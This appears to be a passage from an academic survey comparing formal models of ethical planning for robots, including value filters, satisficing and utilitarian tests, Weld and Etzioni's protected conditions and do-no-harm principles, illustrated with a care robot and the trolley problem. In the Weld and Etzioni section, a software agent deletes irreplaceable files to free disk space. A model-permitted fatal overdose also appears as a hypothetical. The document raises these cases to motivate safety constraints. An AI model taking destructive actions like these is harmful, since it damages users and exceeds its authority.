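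give₂ = ⟨{pain}, {dosed, locked}, {dosed}, {pain}⟩

As long as the cabinet is always either open or locked, the two operators apply in the same states and have the same effects. Definition 6 permits give₂ because *open* no longer appears in its precondition. Whether the patient gets the drug therefore depends on which of two equivalent preconditions the modeller chose.

The definition also discourages the right kind of action. Suppose the robot can call a doctor when a patient is in pain:

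call = ⟨{pain}, ∅, {called}, ∅⟩

The call fails the test because it does not end the pain by itself. Watering the plants passes because it has nothing to do with pain. A robot restricted to O⁺ could therefore water the plants beside a suffering patient but could not use the patient's suffering as a reason to call for help.

The smallest change to the definition is to replace the precondition x with the current state S, so that an action is allowed in S only if S ∩ B ⊆ t. Together with Definition 4, this is the same as requiring that the next state contain nothing unacceptable. O2 and O1' are then both disallowed in {p1, p2}, but unfortunately so is nearly every other action. If a patient were in pain, the robot could take only actions that immediately ended the pain and every other bad thing in the state. Wyner and colleagues mention a similar option, removing all unacceptable propositions,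 which they call "totalitarian", in contrast to the "liberal" option of ignoring them under Definition 4.

A better repair is to drop Definition 6 and use the goal. If M contains the unacceptable propositions, as its informal description suggests, the goal in Example 3 becomes ⟨{p4}, {p1}⟩. The plan [O1, O3] still reaches this goal, but [O2, O3] no longer does, and neither does [O1', O3], so the two descriptions of the same change are now treated alike. The robot may call the doctor, provided the plan as a whole ends the pain. This repair needs no new definition, but it makes the goal harder to reach. If one patient on a ward had incurable pain and M included it, the robot would have no plan, so the modeller would have to limit M to things the robot can change.

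### Losses on the delete list

Definition 4 restricts what an action adds, and nothing restricts what it deletes, apart from Definition 6, which sometimes demands a deletion. An action can therefore destroy something good and still pass. Suppose the care robot's vocabulary includes the acceptable proposition *alive*, and one of its operators is a fatal overdose:

overdose = ⟨{pain, alive}, ∅, ∅, {pain, alive}⟩

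The overdose has an empty add list, so it does not violate Definition 4. It requires *pain* and removes it, so it satisfies Definition 6 positively and achieves the goal ⟨∅, {pain}⟩ in a single step. The Prolog program would reject the overdose, but only because the program rejects any move that adds nothing. If the overdose also made *quiet* true, and *quiet* was acceptable, the program would allow it.

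If the modeller had written the same event as adding *dead* and rated *dead* below the standard, Definition 4 would have barred it. In this model, a loss counts as a harm only if the modeller has expressed it as a new proposition.

*States, Goals and Values*, by Atkinson and Bench-Capon, distinguishes four kinds of goal, according to whether a proposition is true now and whether the agent wants it to be true afterwards. This helps to locate the gap, because STRIPS-VFR supports some of these kinds better than others.

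| Type of goal | Now | Afterwards | Where STRIPS-VFR provides for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | false | true | N |
| Remedy | true | false | M, and in part Definition 6 |
| Avoidance | false | false | Definition 4, for all unacceptable propositions |
| Maintenance | true | true | N, at the end of the plan only |

Avoidance is automatic because Definition 4 covers every unacceptable proposition, so the modeller doesn't have to list any of them in the goal. No general rule like this covers maintenance. The modeller can put *alive* in N, which would rule out the overdose, but has to remember to include each thing worth keeping in every new goal.

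A general rule against deleting any acceptable proposition would be far too strict. The robot could never unlock anything, because *locked* is acceptable, and it could not put down its key. The filter rates only whether the agent can accept a proposition being true, not how bad its loss would be, and the agent can also accept the loss of most acceptable propositions.

Research on side effects in planning treats additions and deletions alike. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues count as a side effect any proposition that was false at the start and is true at the end, unless the goal requires it, and any proposition that was true at the start and is false at the end. They look for the plan with the fewest side effects. Such a count would include the patient's death but treat it the same as any other loss. In Example 3, choosing the plan with the lowest count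 gives the wrong plan, [O2, O3], which has one side effect, the addition of p3. [O1, O3] has two, because the removal of p1 also counts. Klassen and colleagues recognise that a bare count does not distinguish good changes from bad ones, and they suggest giving some changes more weight than others.

They also propose a measure that needs no ratings. A plan has a "goal side effect" on another agent if that agent could have reached some goal before the plan but cannot reach it afterwards. A robot that takes the only screwdriver has this effect on any other agent who needs it to reach a goal. In their main example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on each square it crosses, which animals then cannot enter. A direct route puts three goals out of reach, two for a beaver and one for a raccoon. If the truck cleans up some of the squares behind it, only one goal becomes unreachable.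 The measure catches many losses that nobody thought to rate. A dead patient, for example, can no longer reach any goal by her own actions. But the measure requires a list of the goals that others might have, and it misses the loss of anything not needed for a listed goal.

The smallest repair to STRIPS-VFR keeps its definitions and changes the vocabulary. *Domain-Independent Cost-Optimal Planning in ASP* (2019) describes a mechanical way to do without negative preconditions. For every proposition F, the modeller introduces a second one, not-F, and makes each action that deletes F add not-F, and the other way round. Applied to the overdose, this gives

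overdose = ⟨{pain, alive}, ∅, {not-pain, not-alive}, {pain, alive}⟩

The agent can now rate *not-alive* like any other proposition, and if the rating is below the standard, Definition 4 forbids the overdose. *Locked* and *not-locked* can both be acceptable, so the robot can still open doors. Because the translation is mechanical, no action can be permitted merely because the modeller forgot to describe what it removes.

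Applying the method to every proposition doubles the number of propositions and ratings, but the modeller only needs to apply it to those whose loss would matter. They still have to supply the ratings. If *not-alive* has no rating, it passes the filter, as happened with the collapsed patient.

### What an action pair leaves out

Before it introduces the four-part operators, the paper illustrates its basic idea with simpler actions, each a pair of a precondition and a postcondition. In its Example 2 the acceptable propositions are p1 and p2, and the initial state is {p1, p3}. There are two actions:

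a1 = ⟨{p1}, {p1, p2}⟩

a2 = ⟨{p1}, {p2, p3}⟩

Wyner and colleagues state that a1 is compatible with the agent's values and a2 is not. They do not say whether the second set in each pair is the entire next state or only the propositions that the action makes true, and the two readings give different results.

| Action | Next state if the set is the entire state | Next state if the set lists only additions |
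|---|---|---|
| a1 | {p1, p2} | {p1, p2, p3} |
| a2 | {p2, p3} | {p1, p2, p3} |

The paper's verdict fits both readings, since in either case a2's second set contains the unacceptable p3 and a1's does not. If the set is the entire next state, a1 removes p3 and leaves a wholly acceptable state. If the set lists only additions, p3 stays true by inertia and both actions lead to the same state, so calling a1 compatible means only that it adds nothing bad.

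The paper partly supports each reading. It introduces the example with the idea that actions remove unacceptable propositions and add acceptable ones, and a1 removes something only if the set is the entire next state. But the paper later assumes inertia, and action languages based on propositional logic usually list only the changes, as *Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024) explains.

The fix is to write these actions with four lists as well. If a1 is supposed to remove p3, it should be ⟨{p1}, ∅, {p2}, {p3}⟩. Otherwise it should be ⟨{p1}, ∅, {p2}, ∅⟩. Neither version has to add p1, because the precondition guarantees that it is already true. Definitions 4 and 6 permit both versions, including the one that leaves p3 in place, because p3 is not in the precondition.

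### Choosing between permitted plans

STRIPS-VFR only classifies plans as permitted or forbidden. Wyner and colleagues leave for future work the planning algorithm and a way to choose between two actions that the agent could equally well take. In Example 3, they consider the outcome of [O2, O3] worse than that of [O1, O3], but the agent may follow either plan. A rule that preferred the plan with fewer unacceptable propositions at the end would settle this case, but it would treat an open cabinet and a collapsed patient as equally bad.

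The paper also leaves open whether a goal should describe an ideal state, with everything the agent wants and nothing it doesn't, or something less. An ideal goal is often impossible under the paper's definitions, because an agent may accept both *open* and *locked* but cannot have both in its goal. The agent would first have to choose between them, and the filter provides no way to do so.

The more important omission is actions that are bad in themselves but lead to something good. Wyner and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might take a "suboptimal" action, one not wholly compatible with its values, and that the values it hopes to achieve might justify this, but they do not try to model it. Unlocking the cabinet is such an action for the care robot, as making an incision is for a surgeon.

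In their review of value-based reasoning, Morgan and Wyner distinguish agents that represent a goal explicitly from agents that make each choice according to their values and may reach a good state incidentally. They point out that an agent with an explicit goal can plan ahead, which may mean accepting a suboptimal action in the short term. STRIPS-VFR has features of both. The agent has an explicit goal, but Definition 4 tests each action without regard to that goal, so the agent can plan several steps ahead but cannot accept a small harm on the way.

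Morgan and Wyner (2026) have begun to fill the gap in *Values, Preferences, and the Root of Moral Conflict*. They add preferences that rank actions with respect to the agent's goal. They also discuss what an agent should do when no single action respects all its values. In that situation, STRIPS-VFR may leave the agent with no permitted action.

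## Good enough, best, or better than before

STRIPS-VFR permits an action if everything it makes true is good enough by the agent's standards. A stricter test would require the best state the agent could reach, and a more modest one would require only an improvement on the previous state. The three tests often give different results for the same action.

### Four labels

Wyner and colleagues describe the ethical theory closest to their model as a satisficing, pluralistic, act-based and preferential consequentialism. They argue only that it suits the formalism, not that it is the best theory.

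Satisficing means settling for what is good enough. It responds to the complaint that maximising consequentialism, on which an act is right only if no alternative has better consequences, is too demanding. Slater, in *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* (2023), points out that maximising makes it wrong to go to the cinema or buy a spare pair of shoes, because the time or money could do more good elsewhere. Wyner and colleagues cite a 1984 symposium by Michael Slote and Philip Pettit on a less demanding view, which permits any act whose consequences are good enough. Slote suggested that the threshold might be some percentage of the good the agent could do.

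The label "satisficing" fits the filter only loosely, because the filter sets a floor on each value rather than a threshold on total good. An outcome that scores 5 on well-being and 1 on privacy passes a threshold of 4 on the total but fails a floor of 2 on each value. Under the filter, "good enough" means free of anything the agent rejects, so ten acceptable facts are no better than one, and a state with no facts in it passes. Slote's satisficer has to produce a certain amount of good, whereas an agent that does nothing never violates Definition 4, and only its goal gives it a reason to act.

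"Pluralistic" fits better, since the filter never converts one value into another. But the plurality is lost after sorting, because the planner uses a single list, propBaseClean, which doesn't record whether a missing proposition failed on security or on the taste of the coffee.

Wyner and colleagues use "act-based" to mean that the model evaluates the consequences of a single act. Act consequentialists usually count everything that follows from an act in the circumstances. Definition 4 covers only the add list, which is the same in all circumstances and contains only immediate effects. If the robot unplugs a noisy heart monitor, the operator may add only *quiet*. If the patient's heart stops an hour later and no alarm sounds, the add list does not include that consequence.

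"Preferential" means that the agent tries to satisfy its own value preferences. Preference utilitarians normally count the preferences of everyone affected, but here only the agent's matter. Suppose somebody sets the care robot's standard on well-being to 0. *Pain*, which the robot rates 0, now passes the filter, and the robot may use an operator that causes pain. *Pain* would fail under the patient's profile, but the test doesn't use that profile.

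A callous profile thus permits callous acts. Wyner and colleagues define which actions are acceptable for a given agent with given values, and they say in advance that they are not proposing a "moral machine" that optimises actions by the best moral position. That is a fair disclaimer, but "ethical" in the names of their Prolog rules therefore means only "consistent with this agent's values". They also begin to outline a stricter test, suggesting that two agents can cooperate if the propositions in their intermediate and final states are acceptable to both. Applied to the robot and the patient, this test would rule out causing pain whatever the robot's profile, but it would also let any patient with fussy standards veto the robot's actions.

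### Needlessly worse outcomes

Bradley (2006), in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, formulated several versions of the satisficing view and argued that all of them permit an agent to bring about a worse outcome to prevent a better one. Slater illustrates the problem with a case from Tim Mulgan. A trolley carrying ten people is heading for a cliff. The agent can stop it by pushing a heavy sandbag into its path, or by shooting a bystander, Bob, so that his body falls onto the tracks. Either act saves the ten, but the shooting kills Bob, so it does only 90% as much good. If 90% is good enough, the agent may shoot him. A higher threshold would rule this out, but one high enough to exclude every such case would make the theory nearly as demanding as the one it was meant to replace.

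The filter handles Bob's case better than a threshold on total good. If *Bob dead* falls below the agent's standard and the modeller has put it on the add list, Definition 4 forbids the shooting however many people it would save. The filter does worse when the agent simply leaves some good undone. Suppose that two patients are in pain and the care robot can release either one dose or two from a dispenser, with the same effort:

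treatOne = ⟨{pain₁}, ∅, {dosed₁}, {pain₁}⟩

treatBoth = ⟨{pain₁, pain₂}, ∅, {dosed₁, dosed₂}, {pain₁, pain₂}⟩

Both actions add only acceptable propositions and remove the pain that is their precondition, so Definitions 4 and 6 permit both. If the goal is to end the first patient's pain, the robot is allowed to leave the second patient suffering for no reason.

Including both pains in the goal would solve this case, but not one in which every option meets the robot's standard. Suppose two equally cheap drugs both end the pain, but one leaves the patient drowsy and the other leaves her alert. If the robot's standard for well-being is 2 and it rates *drowsy* 2 and *alert* 4, both propositions pass, so the robot may choose the drug that makes her drowsy.

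The best reply to Bradley allows an agent to do less than the best only when doing better would be a greater burden. *Willpower Satisficing* (Chappell 2019) develops a version of this view, and Slater states its general form as a rule with two parts. The agent must do at least as much good as it could with a certain required level of effort. If it makes a greater effort, it must do as much good as that effort allows. The second part deals with a case from Joe Horton, in which a building is about to crush two children. A passer-by can save one or both, and either rescue will crush the passer-by's arms. Morality may not require this sacrifice, but a passer-by who makes it must save both children.

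A planner could adopt the second part by rejecting a plan whenever another permitted plan for the same goal costs no more and ends in a better state. The filter does not rank states, but it does support a partial ranking. With B as the set of unacceptable propositions, let S′ be better than S if

S′ ∩ B ⊂ S ∩ B

This means that S contains everything unacceptable in S′, plus something else unacceptable. *pain₂* remains after treatOne, but nothing unacceptable remains after treatBoth, so the robot has to treat both patients. The rule also selects [O1, O3] over [O2, O3] in Example 3, since both plans have two steps and only [O2, O3] leaves p1 true. It never treats an open cabinet and a collapsed patient as equally bad, because neither set contains the other. For the same reason, it cannot rank two plans when each leaves something unacceptable that the other doesn't. To choose *alert* over *drowsy*,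 the planner would have to compare the ratings as well.

Slater argues that the effort rule still permits too much. Suppose an agent is free to do nothing, five units of effort would produce 10 units of happiness, and slightly more effort would produce 10,000. The rule lets the agent choose the 10. It also lets the agent shoot Bob if that is slightly easier than pushing the sandbag. *When Enough Is Not Enough* (Weber, 2025) proposes requiring a sufficiently high ratio of good to burden instead of a threshold on either one. If the larger benefit in Slater's example takes six units of effort, the two ratios are 2 and about 1,667, so a required ratio of 100 would exclude the smaller benefit. But a ratio alone does not protect Bob, because a net nine lives for five units of effort is a better ratio than ten lives for six. The filter's flat prohibition on *Bob dead* is more useful here than any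 of these refinements.

People are sometimes permitted to do less than the best because the best would demand too much of them. It is doubtful whether a robot should have this excuse. A care robot has no willpower to exhaust or leisure to give up, and its time and battery matter mainly because people need them. A stronger reason for letting a machine settle for good enough is that it is hard to establish what is best.

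### The best reachable state

Lindner and colleagues define the moral utility of a state as the sum of the utilities of the facts in it. A plan that ends in state sₙ is permissible under their utilitarian principle if and only if

u(sₙ) ≥ u(s′) for every reachable state s′

Suppose that in the original example, with one patient and a locked cabinet, *pain* has a utility of −10, *open* has −1, and every other fact has 0. The robot can reach three states.

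| Actions | State | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| none | {pain, locked, key} | −10 |
| [unlock] | {pain, key, open} | −11 |
| [unlock, give] | {key, open, dosed} | −1 |

Unlocking the cabinet lowers the utility by 1, but the whole plan raises it by 9, and no reachable state is better. The utilitarian test therefore permits the plan that STRIPS-VFR forbids. The test depends only on the final state, so it can favour an early loss that leads to a later gain.

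The test also catches the open cabinet as soon as the robot is able to close it. Suppose we add this action:

lock = ⟨{key, open}, ∅, {locked}, {open}⟩

The plan [unlock, give, lock] ends in {key, locked, dosed}, which has a utility of 0, so stopping after the second step is no longer permissible, even though the goal doesn't mention the cabinet. With two patients and a utility of −10 for each one's pain, the robot must likewise treat both to pass the test.

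A drawback of this vigilance is that the comparison includes reachable states unrelated to the robot's task. If someone sends the robot for coffee and it could also relieve a patient's pain two wards away, a plan that only fetches the coffee is impermissible. If every best state violates the goal, no plan for that goal is permissible. The complaint about the cinema and the spare shoes applies here too, and the modeller can avoid it only by leaving the distant patient out of the model or giving her pain no weight.

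The test also doesn't account for how long anything lasts. A robot that waits for ten steps before it unlocks the cabinet prolongs the patient's pain but may reach the same final state as one that unlocks it immediately. Lindner and colleagues leave it to the modeller to record such facts in the state, for example with a proposition *waited* that stays true once the patient has had to wait.

Checking whether a plan passes the utilitarian test is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as deciding whether a planning problem has any solution. The first half of the proof shows that polynomial memory is enough. To show that a plan is impermissible, a program can guess a state with a higher utility and then guess a route to it one action at a time. The route may be extremely long, but the program only has to store the current state and the number of steps so far. A standard theorem guarantees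 that a program that cannot guess can do the same in polynomial memory.

The second half turns any planning problem into a moral question:

1. Add two propositions, g₁ and g₂, which are false at the start. Each has a utility of 1 when true, and everything else has a utility of 0.
2. Add an action a₁ that can make g₁ true in any state, and an action a₂ that can make g₂ true only in a state that satisfies the original goal.
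3. Make g₁ the new goal, and consider the plan [a₁]. Its final state has a utility of 1.
4. The only better states have a utility of 2, and the agent can reach one only if it can reach the original goal. The plan [a₁] is therefore permissible exactly when the original problem has no solution.

A quick method for judging such plans would thus also be a quick method for telling whether any given planning problem is solvable. For the care robot, g₁ could be a routine report at the end of the shift and g₂ a report that the patient is free of pain. The robot can't know that the routine report is enough until it has ruled out every possible way of relieving the pain.

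By comparison, checking a plan against Definition 4 is easy, since a program only has to look up each added proposition in propBaseClean. The rule against needlessly worse plans falls between the two in difficulty. If a plan's cost is its number of steps, a counterexample is another plan that is no longer than the first, and a program can check a proposed counterexample in polynomial time. The rule is easier to check because it ignores longer plans, but for the same reason it would not require the robot to lock the cabinet again, which takes a third step.

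### Promoting and demoting values

STRIPS-VFR sometimes forbids an action that would improve the world by the agent's own values. Suppose that the only available drug can reduce a patient's severe pain to moderate pain, and that both fall below the robot's standard:

ease = ⟨{severe}, ∅, {moderate}, {severe}⟩

Definition 4 forbids the action because it adds *moderate*, so the robot must leave the patient in severe pain. The utilitarian test permits the action if no better state is reachable. A standard that compares the new state with the old one permits it without any search. *Progressive Consequentialism* (Jamieson and Elliot, 2009) proposes a moral theory of this kind, which judges agents by whether they make the world better.

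The formal counterpart is AATS+V, short for action-based alternating transition system with values. An AATS contains a set of states, a set of agents, the actions open to each agent, and a function that gives the next state for each combination of actions the agents may take together. Atkinson and Bench-Capon add a set of values V and a function that labels every change from one state to another:

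δ: Q × Q × V → {+, −, =}

Q is the set of states. The labels mean that the change promotes the value, demotes it or leaves it unaffected. The same final state can receive different labels depending on where the agent started. In their example, ending up with 100 promotes wealth only if the agent had less than 100 before. Easing the patient's pain receives a "+" on well-being, although she is still in pain afterwards.

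A "+" gives the agent an argument for acting, which other arguments can defeat. Atkinson and Bench-Capon generate objections from a list of seventeen critical questions, such as whether the action has a side effect that demotes another value or whether there is another way to promote the same value. The agent then settles conflicts between values by ranking them. The labels don't record how much an action promotes a value. Treating one patient and treating both each receive a "+" on well-being, so Bradley's objection applies here too.

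Unlocking the cabinet is another difficulty, because it demotes security and does nothing yet for the patient. Atkinson and Bench-Capon acknowledge that their scheme looks only one step ahead. Luo, Liao and Gabbay extend the labels to whole plans in *Value-based Practical Reasoning* (2022). They define a plan as promoting a value if at least one of its actions promotes it, and as demoting a value if at least one of its actions demotes it. In their example, a robot goes to a pharmacy to buy medicine. A short cut through the neighbour's garden demotes privacy, and crossing the road away from the crosswalk demotes safety. The route over the crosswalk promotes safety but leads through water, which is bad for the robot.

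Luo and colleagues note that a plan can both promote and demote the same value. The care robot's plan [unlock, give, lock] does this with security, and a reader cannot tell from the labels that security ends up where it began. Applying δ once, to the plan's first and last states, gives a more useful result here, with a "+" on well-being and an "=" on security.

Wyner and colleagues have a different complaint, that an agent in AATS+V keeps promoting a value that has already reached a satisfactory level. They write that one beer can promote happiness but eight cannot, because eight lead to a hangover. The example does not quite support the complaint, because δ takes both the old state and the new one, so a modeller can label the first beer "+" and the eighth "−". However, the basic formalism lacks a statement of how much is enough, from which such labels would follow.

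Atkinson and Bench-Capon distinguish values that an agent maximises from values that it merely satisfies. Let x be the level of a value before the change, y the level after it, and T the agent's threshold.

| Attitude to the value | "+" if | "−" if |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise | y > x | y < x |
| Satisfy up to T | x < T and y > x | y < T and y < x |

Every other change is neutral. For a drinker with a happiness threshold of 3, a first beer that raises happiness from 1 to 3 promotes the value, a second that raises it to 4 is neutral, and an eighth that lowers it to 1 demotes the value. Wyner and colleagues consider the mechanisms for maximising and satisficing in an extended AATS+V "very complex". The rules in the table are short, but they require states that record levels as well as true-or-false propositions.

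Thresholds of this kind can produce surprising behaviour. Atkinson and Bench-Capon consider employees who work eight hours a day at a rate of 10 and may take on a ninth hour. Suppose one of them is satisfied with an income of 80 and 15 hours of free time. She already earns 80, so she has no financial reason to work longer, even at a higher rate. If the employer cuts the rate to 9, she earns only 72. A ninth hour would bring her to 81 and still leave her 15 free hours, so she accepts it. The result does not depend on whether she ranks money above leisure.

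The threshold T resembles the filter's standard, but the rule also counts improvements that fall short of it, which is why it can recommend easing the pain. The rule goes wrong when things are getting worse on their own. Suppose a patient is deteriorating and the robot's treatment slows the decline without stopping it. If she is below the threshold, the change demotes well-being and gets a "−", just as it would if the robot did nothing. To credit the treatment, the model has to compare the patient's condition with what it would have been without the robot.

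## Causing, preventing and allowing harm

In *Act and Ability*, a chapter of *Norm and Action*, the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright (1963) explains what an act is partly by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the agent. He describes acts by the changes they bring about, much as in STRIPS, but he also asks whether the change would have happened "of itself", meaning from natural causes.

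### Acts and forbearances

Let p be the proposition that a door is open. It may be true or false beforehand, and in either case it may stay as it is or change if nobody interferes. Each of these four situations gives the agent an opportunity for one kind of act.

| Door beforehand | Without the agent | Act | Forbearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| closed | stays closed | produce p (open the door) | leave it closed |
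| open | stays open | destroy p (close the door) | leave it open |
| open | closes | preserve p (hold it open) | let it close |
| closed | opens | suppress p (hold it shut) | let it open |

An agent forbears to do something if it can do it but doesn't. Nobody forbears to change the weather, because nobody can change it. In *The Logic of Action*, the next chapter of the book, von Wright explains that the eight acts and forbearances exclude one another, but they cover every case only if the agent can perform all four acts. An agent can have any of these abilities without the others. People can kill one another, for example, but cannot raise the dead.

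Plain STRIPS can represent only the first two rows. An operator produces the propositions on its add list and destroys those on its delete list. Everything else stays as it was by inertia, so an open door never closes by itself. The agent therefore has nothing to preserve or suppress, and it cannot forbear from doing either. A robot in plain STRIPS can cause a harm or leave an existing one in place, but it cannot prevent a harm or let one happen.

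The other two rows come from exogenous events. Let Δ(S, o) be the state that results when the agent takes action o in state S and any events due at that point then occur, and let ε be the action of waiting. If p is true in S, false in Δ(S, ε) and true in Δ(S, o), the agent has preserved p, because waiting would have let it become false. Comparing an action with waiting also gives the right result for a treatment that only slows a patient's decline. Suppose her condition would fall from 5 to 2 without treatment but falls only to 4 with it. The treatment then counts as a gain of 2, whereas a comparison with her earlier condition would make it look like a loss of 1.

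### Protected conditions

In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) gave a classical planner rules against harm. The title refers to the law in Isaac Asimov's stories that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. In one of their examples, a user tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90%. The agent does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody has copied to tape.

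Their planner lets the user protect a condition C in either of two ways. Let W₀ be the initial state, W₁ to Wₙ the states after each of the plan's n actions, and G the goal. C may contain variables, such as f for any file, and θ replaces them with particular objects. The sign ⊨ means "makes true".

dont-disturb(C): for every θ and every j from 1 to n, if W₀ ⊨ Cθ then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

restore(C): for every θ, if W₀ ⊨ Cθ then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ

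Under dont-disturb, a condition that is true at the start must still be true after every step. Under restore, it only has to be true at the end, unless the goal requires it to be false. A dont-disturb constraint outranks the goal, so the agent must refuse an order that it cannot carry out safely. The goal outranks restore constraints, so an agent that cannot satisfy both achieves the goal.

Both definitions use the initial state as their reference point. If everyone can already read a private file, the agent does not have to protect it. As a result, dont-disturb constraints can never contradict each other. Constraints on both P and ¬P only require the agent to leave P as it is. Weld and Etzioni write this as a single constraint on P ∧ ¬P, but by their definition that constraint protects nothing, because P ∧ ¬P is never true in the initial state.

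With slightly simplified names, the constraint for the files is:

dont-disturb(on-tape(f) ∨ exists(f))

Suppose a constraint forbids deleting any file that is not on tape. Before the planner adds an action to a plan, it works out when each effect of the action would violate the constraint. If the action deletes paper.tex, it violates the constraint when paper.tex is not on tape. The planner then has four possible ways to repair the plan.

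| Repair | How it works | Deleting paper.tex |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | Accept the action because its effect was already true at the start | Not possible, because the file exists |
| Confront | If the effect is conditional, make its condition false before acting | Not possible, because the deletion is unconditional |
| Evade | Keep the effect but change the circumstances that make it a violation | Copy the file to tape |
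| Refuse | Drop the action and look for another way to reach the goal | Free some space elsewhere |

If the tape drive is broken and there is nothing else to delete, the agent must leave the disk full. The check is fast. Its running time grows with the number of the action's effects multiplied by the length of the constraint.

These constraints solve two of the care robot's earlier problems. The constraint dont-disturb(*alive*) rules out the fatal overdose that Definition 4 of STRIPS-VFR permits, because dont-disturb covers deletions as well as additions. Protecting *locked* in the same way would leave the patient in pain, but restore(*locked*) leads to the plan [unlock, give, lock]. If the robot had no way to lock the cabinet again, it would still give the drug. The modeller could sensibly use dont-disturb for losses the agent cannot reverse, such as a death, and restore for most others.

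To satisfy restore constraints, the planner finds a safe plan for the goal and then adds a clean-up goal for each condition the plan has disturbed. It abandons any clean-up goal it cannot achieve. This method can miss a tidy plan, because if two actions would serve the goal equally well, the planner may choose the one whose mess cannot be cleaned up. Weld and Etzioni did not encounter this problem in the cases they investigated. They attribute this partly to most actions in kitchens and file systems being reversible.

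They assume that only the agent changes the world, so their constraints do not require it to protect people from anything else. They consider adding an argument to specify whose actions a constraint covers. With "Sam" as the argument, the agent would tidy up after Sam and try to stop him from doing damage. But the agent doesn't know Sam's goals and might tidy things away while he is still using them. If it can observe only part of the world, it might also reject useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers.

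### The trolley at the switch

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it to a side track, where it will kill one. Lindner and colleagues encode the case with four variables. *Men* stands for the five people and *man* for the one, and each can be alive or dead. *Tram* can be at the start, on the left track or on the right track, and *lever* can be left or right. Initially, everyone is alive, the trolley is at the start and the lever is set to the right, towards the five. The goal is men=alive.

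The bystander's only action apart from waiting is *pull*, which moves the lever to its other position. The trolley moves through an exogenous event, *advance*, which occurs at time points 1 and 2:

```
if tram=start and lever=right, then tram:=right
if tram=start and lever=left,  then tram:=left
if tram=right, then men:=dead
if tram=left,  then man:=dead
```

The utilities are 5 for men=alive, −5 for men=dead, 1 for man=alive and −1 for man=dead. Everything else, including *pull*, has a utility of 0.

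| | [pull] | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| After time point 1 | lever=left, tram=left | lever=right, tram=right |
| After time point 2 | men=alive, man=dead | men=dead, man=alive |
| Utility of the final state | 5 − 1 = 4 | −5 + 1 = −4 |

The bystander has to pull the lever immediately, because by the second step the trolley has already passed the switch.

Von Wright distinguishes the result of an act from its consequences. The result is part of the act by definition, as the window being open is part of opening it. A consequence, such as the room cooling, also depends on circumstances, here the temperature outside. The result of *pull* is the new position of the lever, and the man's death is a consequence. Definition 4 checks only what an action adds, so it would permit *pull* even for an agent that rates man=dead as unacceptable. A test must follow the events to the end to account for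 his death.

The utilitarian test does this, and it requires the bystander to pull the lever. The do-no-harm principle of Lindner and colleagues also follows the events but gives the opposite verdict. Let π be a plan with final state sₙ. The plan is permissible under do-no-harm if and only if, for every fact f that is true in sₙ and has u(f) < 0,

f is also true in the final state of every plan made from π by replacing some of its actions with ε

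In other words, every harm present at the end must still be there no matter which actions the agent skips. If skipping an action makes a later one impossible, the later action has no effect.

The plan [pull] ends with man=dead. If the bystander skips *pull*, the man lives, so the plan is impermissible. Doing nothing ends with men=dead, but it contains no actions to skip, so it is permissible. For the same reason, doing nothing passes the do-no-harm test in every planning problem, however much harm the agent could have prevented. The test uses only the signs of the utilities, so pulling the lever would be impermissible even if it saved a million people.

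The principle also gives the wrong result when an agent can reduce a harm but not remove it. Suppose a variable for the patient's pain can be severe, moderate or none, and the first two values have negative utilities. The only drug reduces severe pain to moderate, so the plan to give it ends with pain=moderate. Without the drug, the pain would be severe and pain=moderate would be false, so the test counts the moderate pain as a harm that the robot caused. The modeller can avoid this by using two propositions, *in pain* and *in severe pain*. The drug then makes the second false and leaves the first true, as it would have been without the drug.

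### Why the test skips subsets

Suppose the care robot props open both the front and back doors of a ward, and a confused patient wanders off if either is open. The patient stays on the ward only if the robot skips both actions. A test that skipped one action at a time would therefore find that neither did any harm.

Comparing the whole plan with doing nothing would solve this case but fail in another. Suppose a patient is in pain, and the robot relieves the pain and later causes it again. She would also have been in pain if the robot had done nothing, so this comparison shows no harm. Comparing the plan with one that omits only the last action does show the harm, because she would then have been free of pain. Lindner and colleagues consider every subset of the plan's actions to cover both kinds of case. The constraints of Weld and Etzioni would allow the robot to cause the pain again, because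 she was already in pain at the start.

The subsets contain only the agent's own actions. Von Wright discusses two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. He holds that each of them killed the victim, because a change happens "of itself" only if no agent brings it about. If only one person had fired and the victim had died of a stroke at that moment, the shooter would not have killed him. In the model of Lindner and colleagues, the other shot and the stroke would both be exogenous events. The victim dies in both cases even if the agent does not shoot, so do-no-harm permits the shot. This seems right for the stroke, at least as a judgement about who caused the death, but wrong for the two shooters.

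Skipping subsets can also mean blaming an agent for harm it only failed to prevent. In *Moral Planning*, a student project at the University of Freiburg, Benninger (2018) wrote a planner that searches for do-no-harm plans and tested it on Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes crates onto goal squares. His version adds a cat that the player can run over and a train that crashes if a crate is on the track.

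In one example, a crate is on the track from the start. The player walks past it and pushes a different crate to the goal, and the train crashes, as it would have if the player had stood still. Suppose the plan's actions are "move right", "move right" and "push up". If the player skips the first move, the remaining two actions happen to push the crate off the track. Skipping some of the plan's actions can therefore prevent the crash, so the plan is impermissible. In the usual encoding, however, each action also names the squares involved. After the skipped move the player is on the wrong square, so the later actions have no effect, the train still crashes, and the plan is permissible.

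The second verdict seems better, because the player did not put the crate on the track, and do-no-harm is supposed to forbid causing harm but allow failing to prevent it. Benninger, however, considers this verdict wrong and rewrites the actions to avoid it. Either way, the verdict should not depend on whether an action's name includes the square where it starts.

### Failing to prevent harm

Lindner and colleagues also define a stricter test, the Asimovian principle, based on both halves of Asimov's law. A plan is permissible if and only if every harmful fact in its final state also holds at the end of every alternative plan. The alternatives need not reach the agent's goal. Any plan that passes this test also passes do-no-harm, because the alternatives include the plans with skipped actions. But doing nothing no longer passes automatically. In von Wright's terms, the principle also forbids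 the agent to let a harm happen or to leave one in place.

No plan passes the Asimovian test in the switch case. If the bystander pulls the lever, the man dies, though he would have lived if the bystander had done nothing. If the bystander does nothing, the five die, though pulling the lever would have saved them. The test applies to each harm separately, so it doesn't account for the fact that no plan avoids both.

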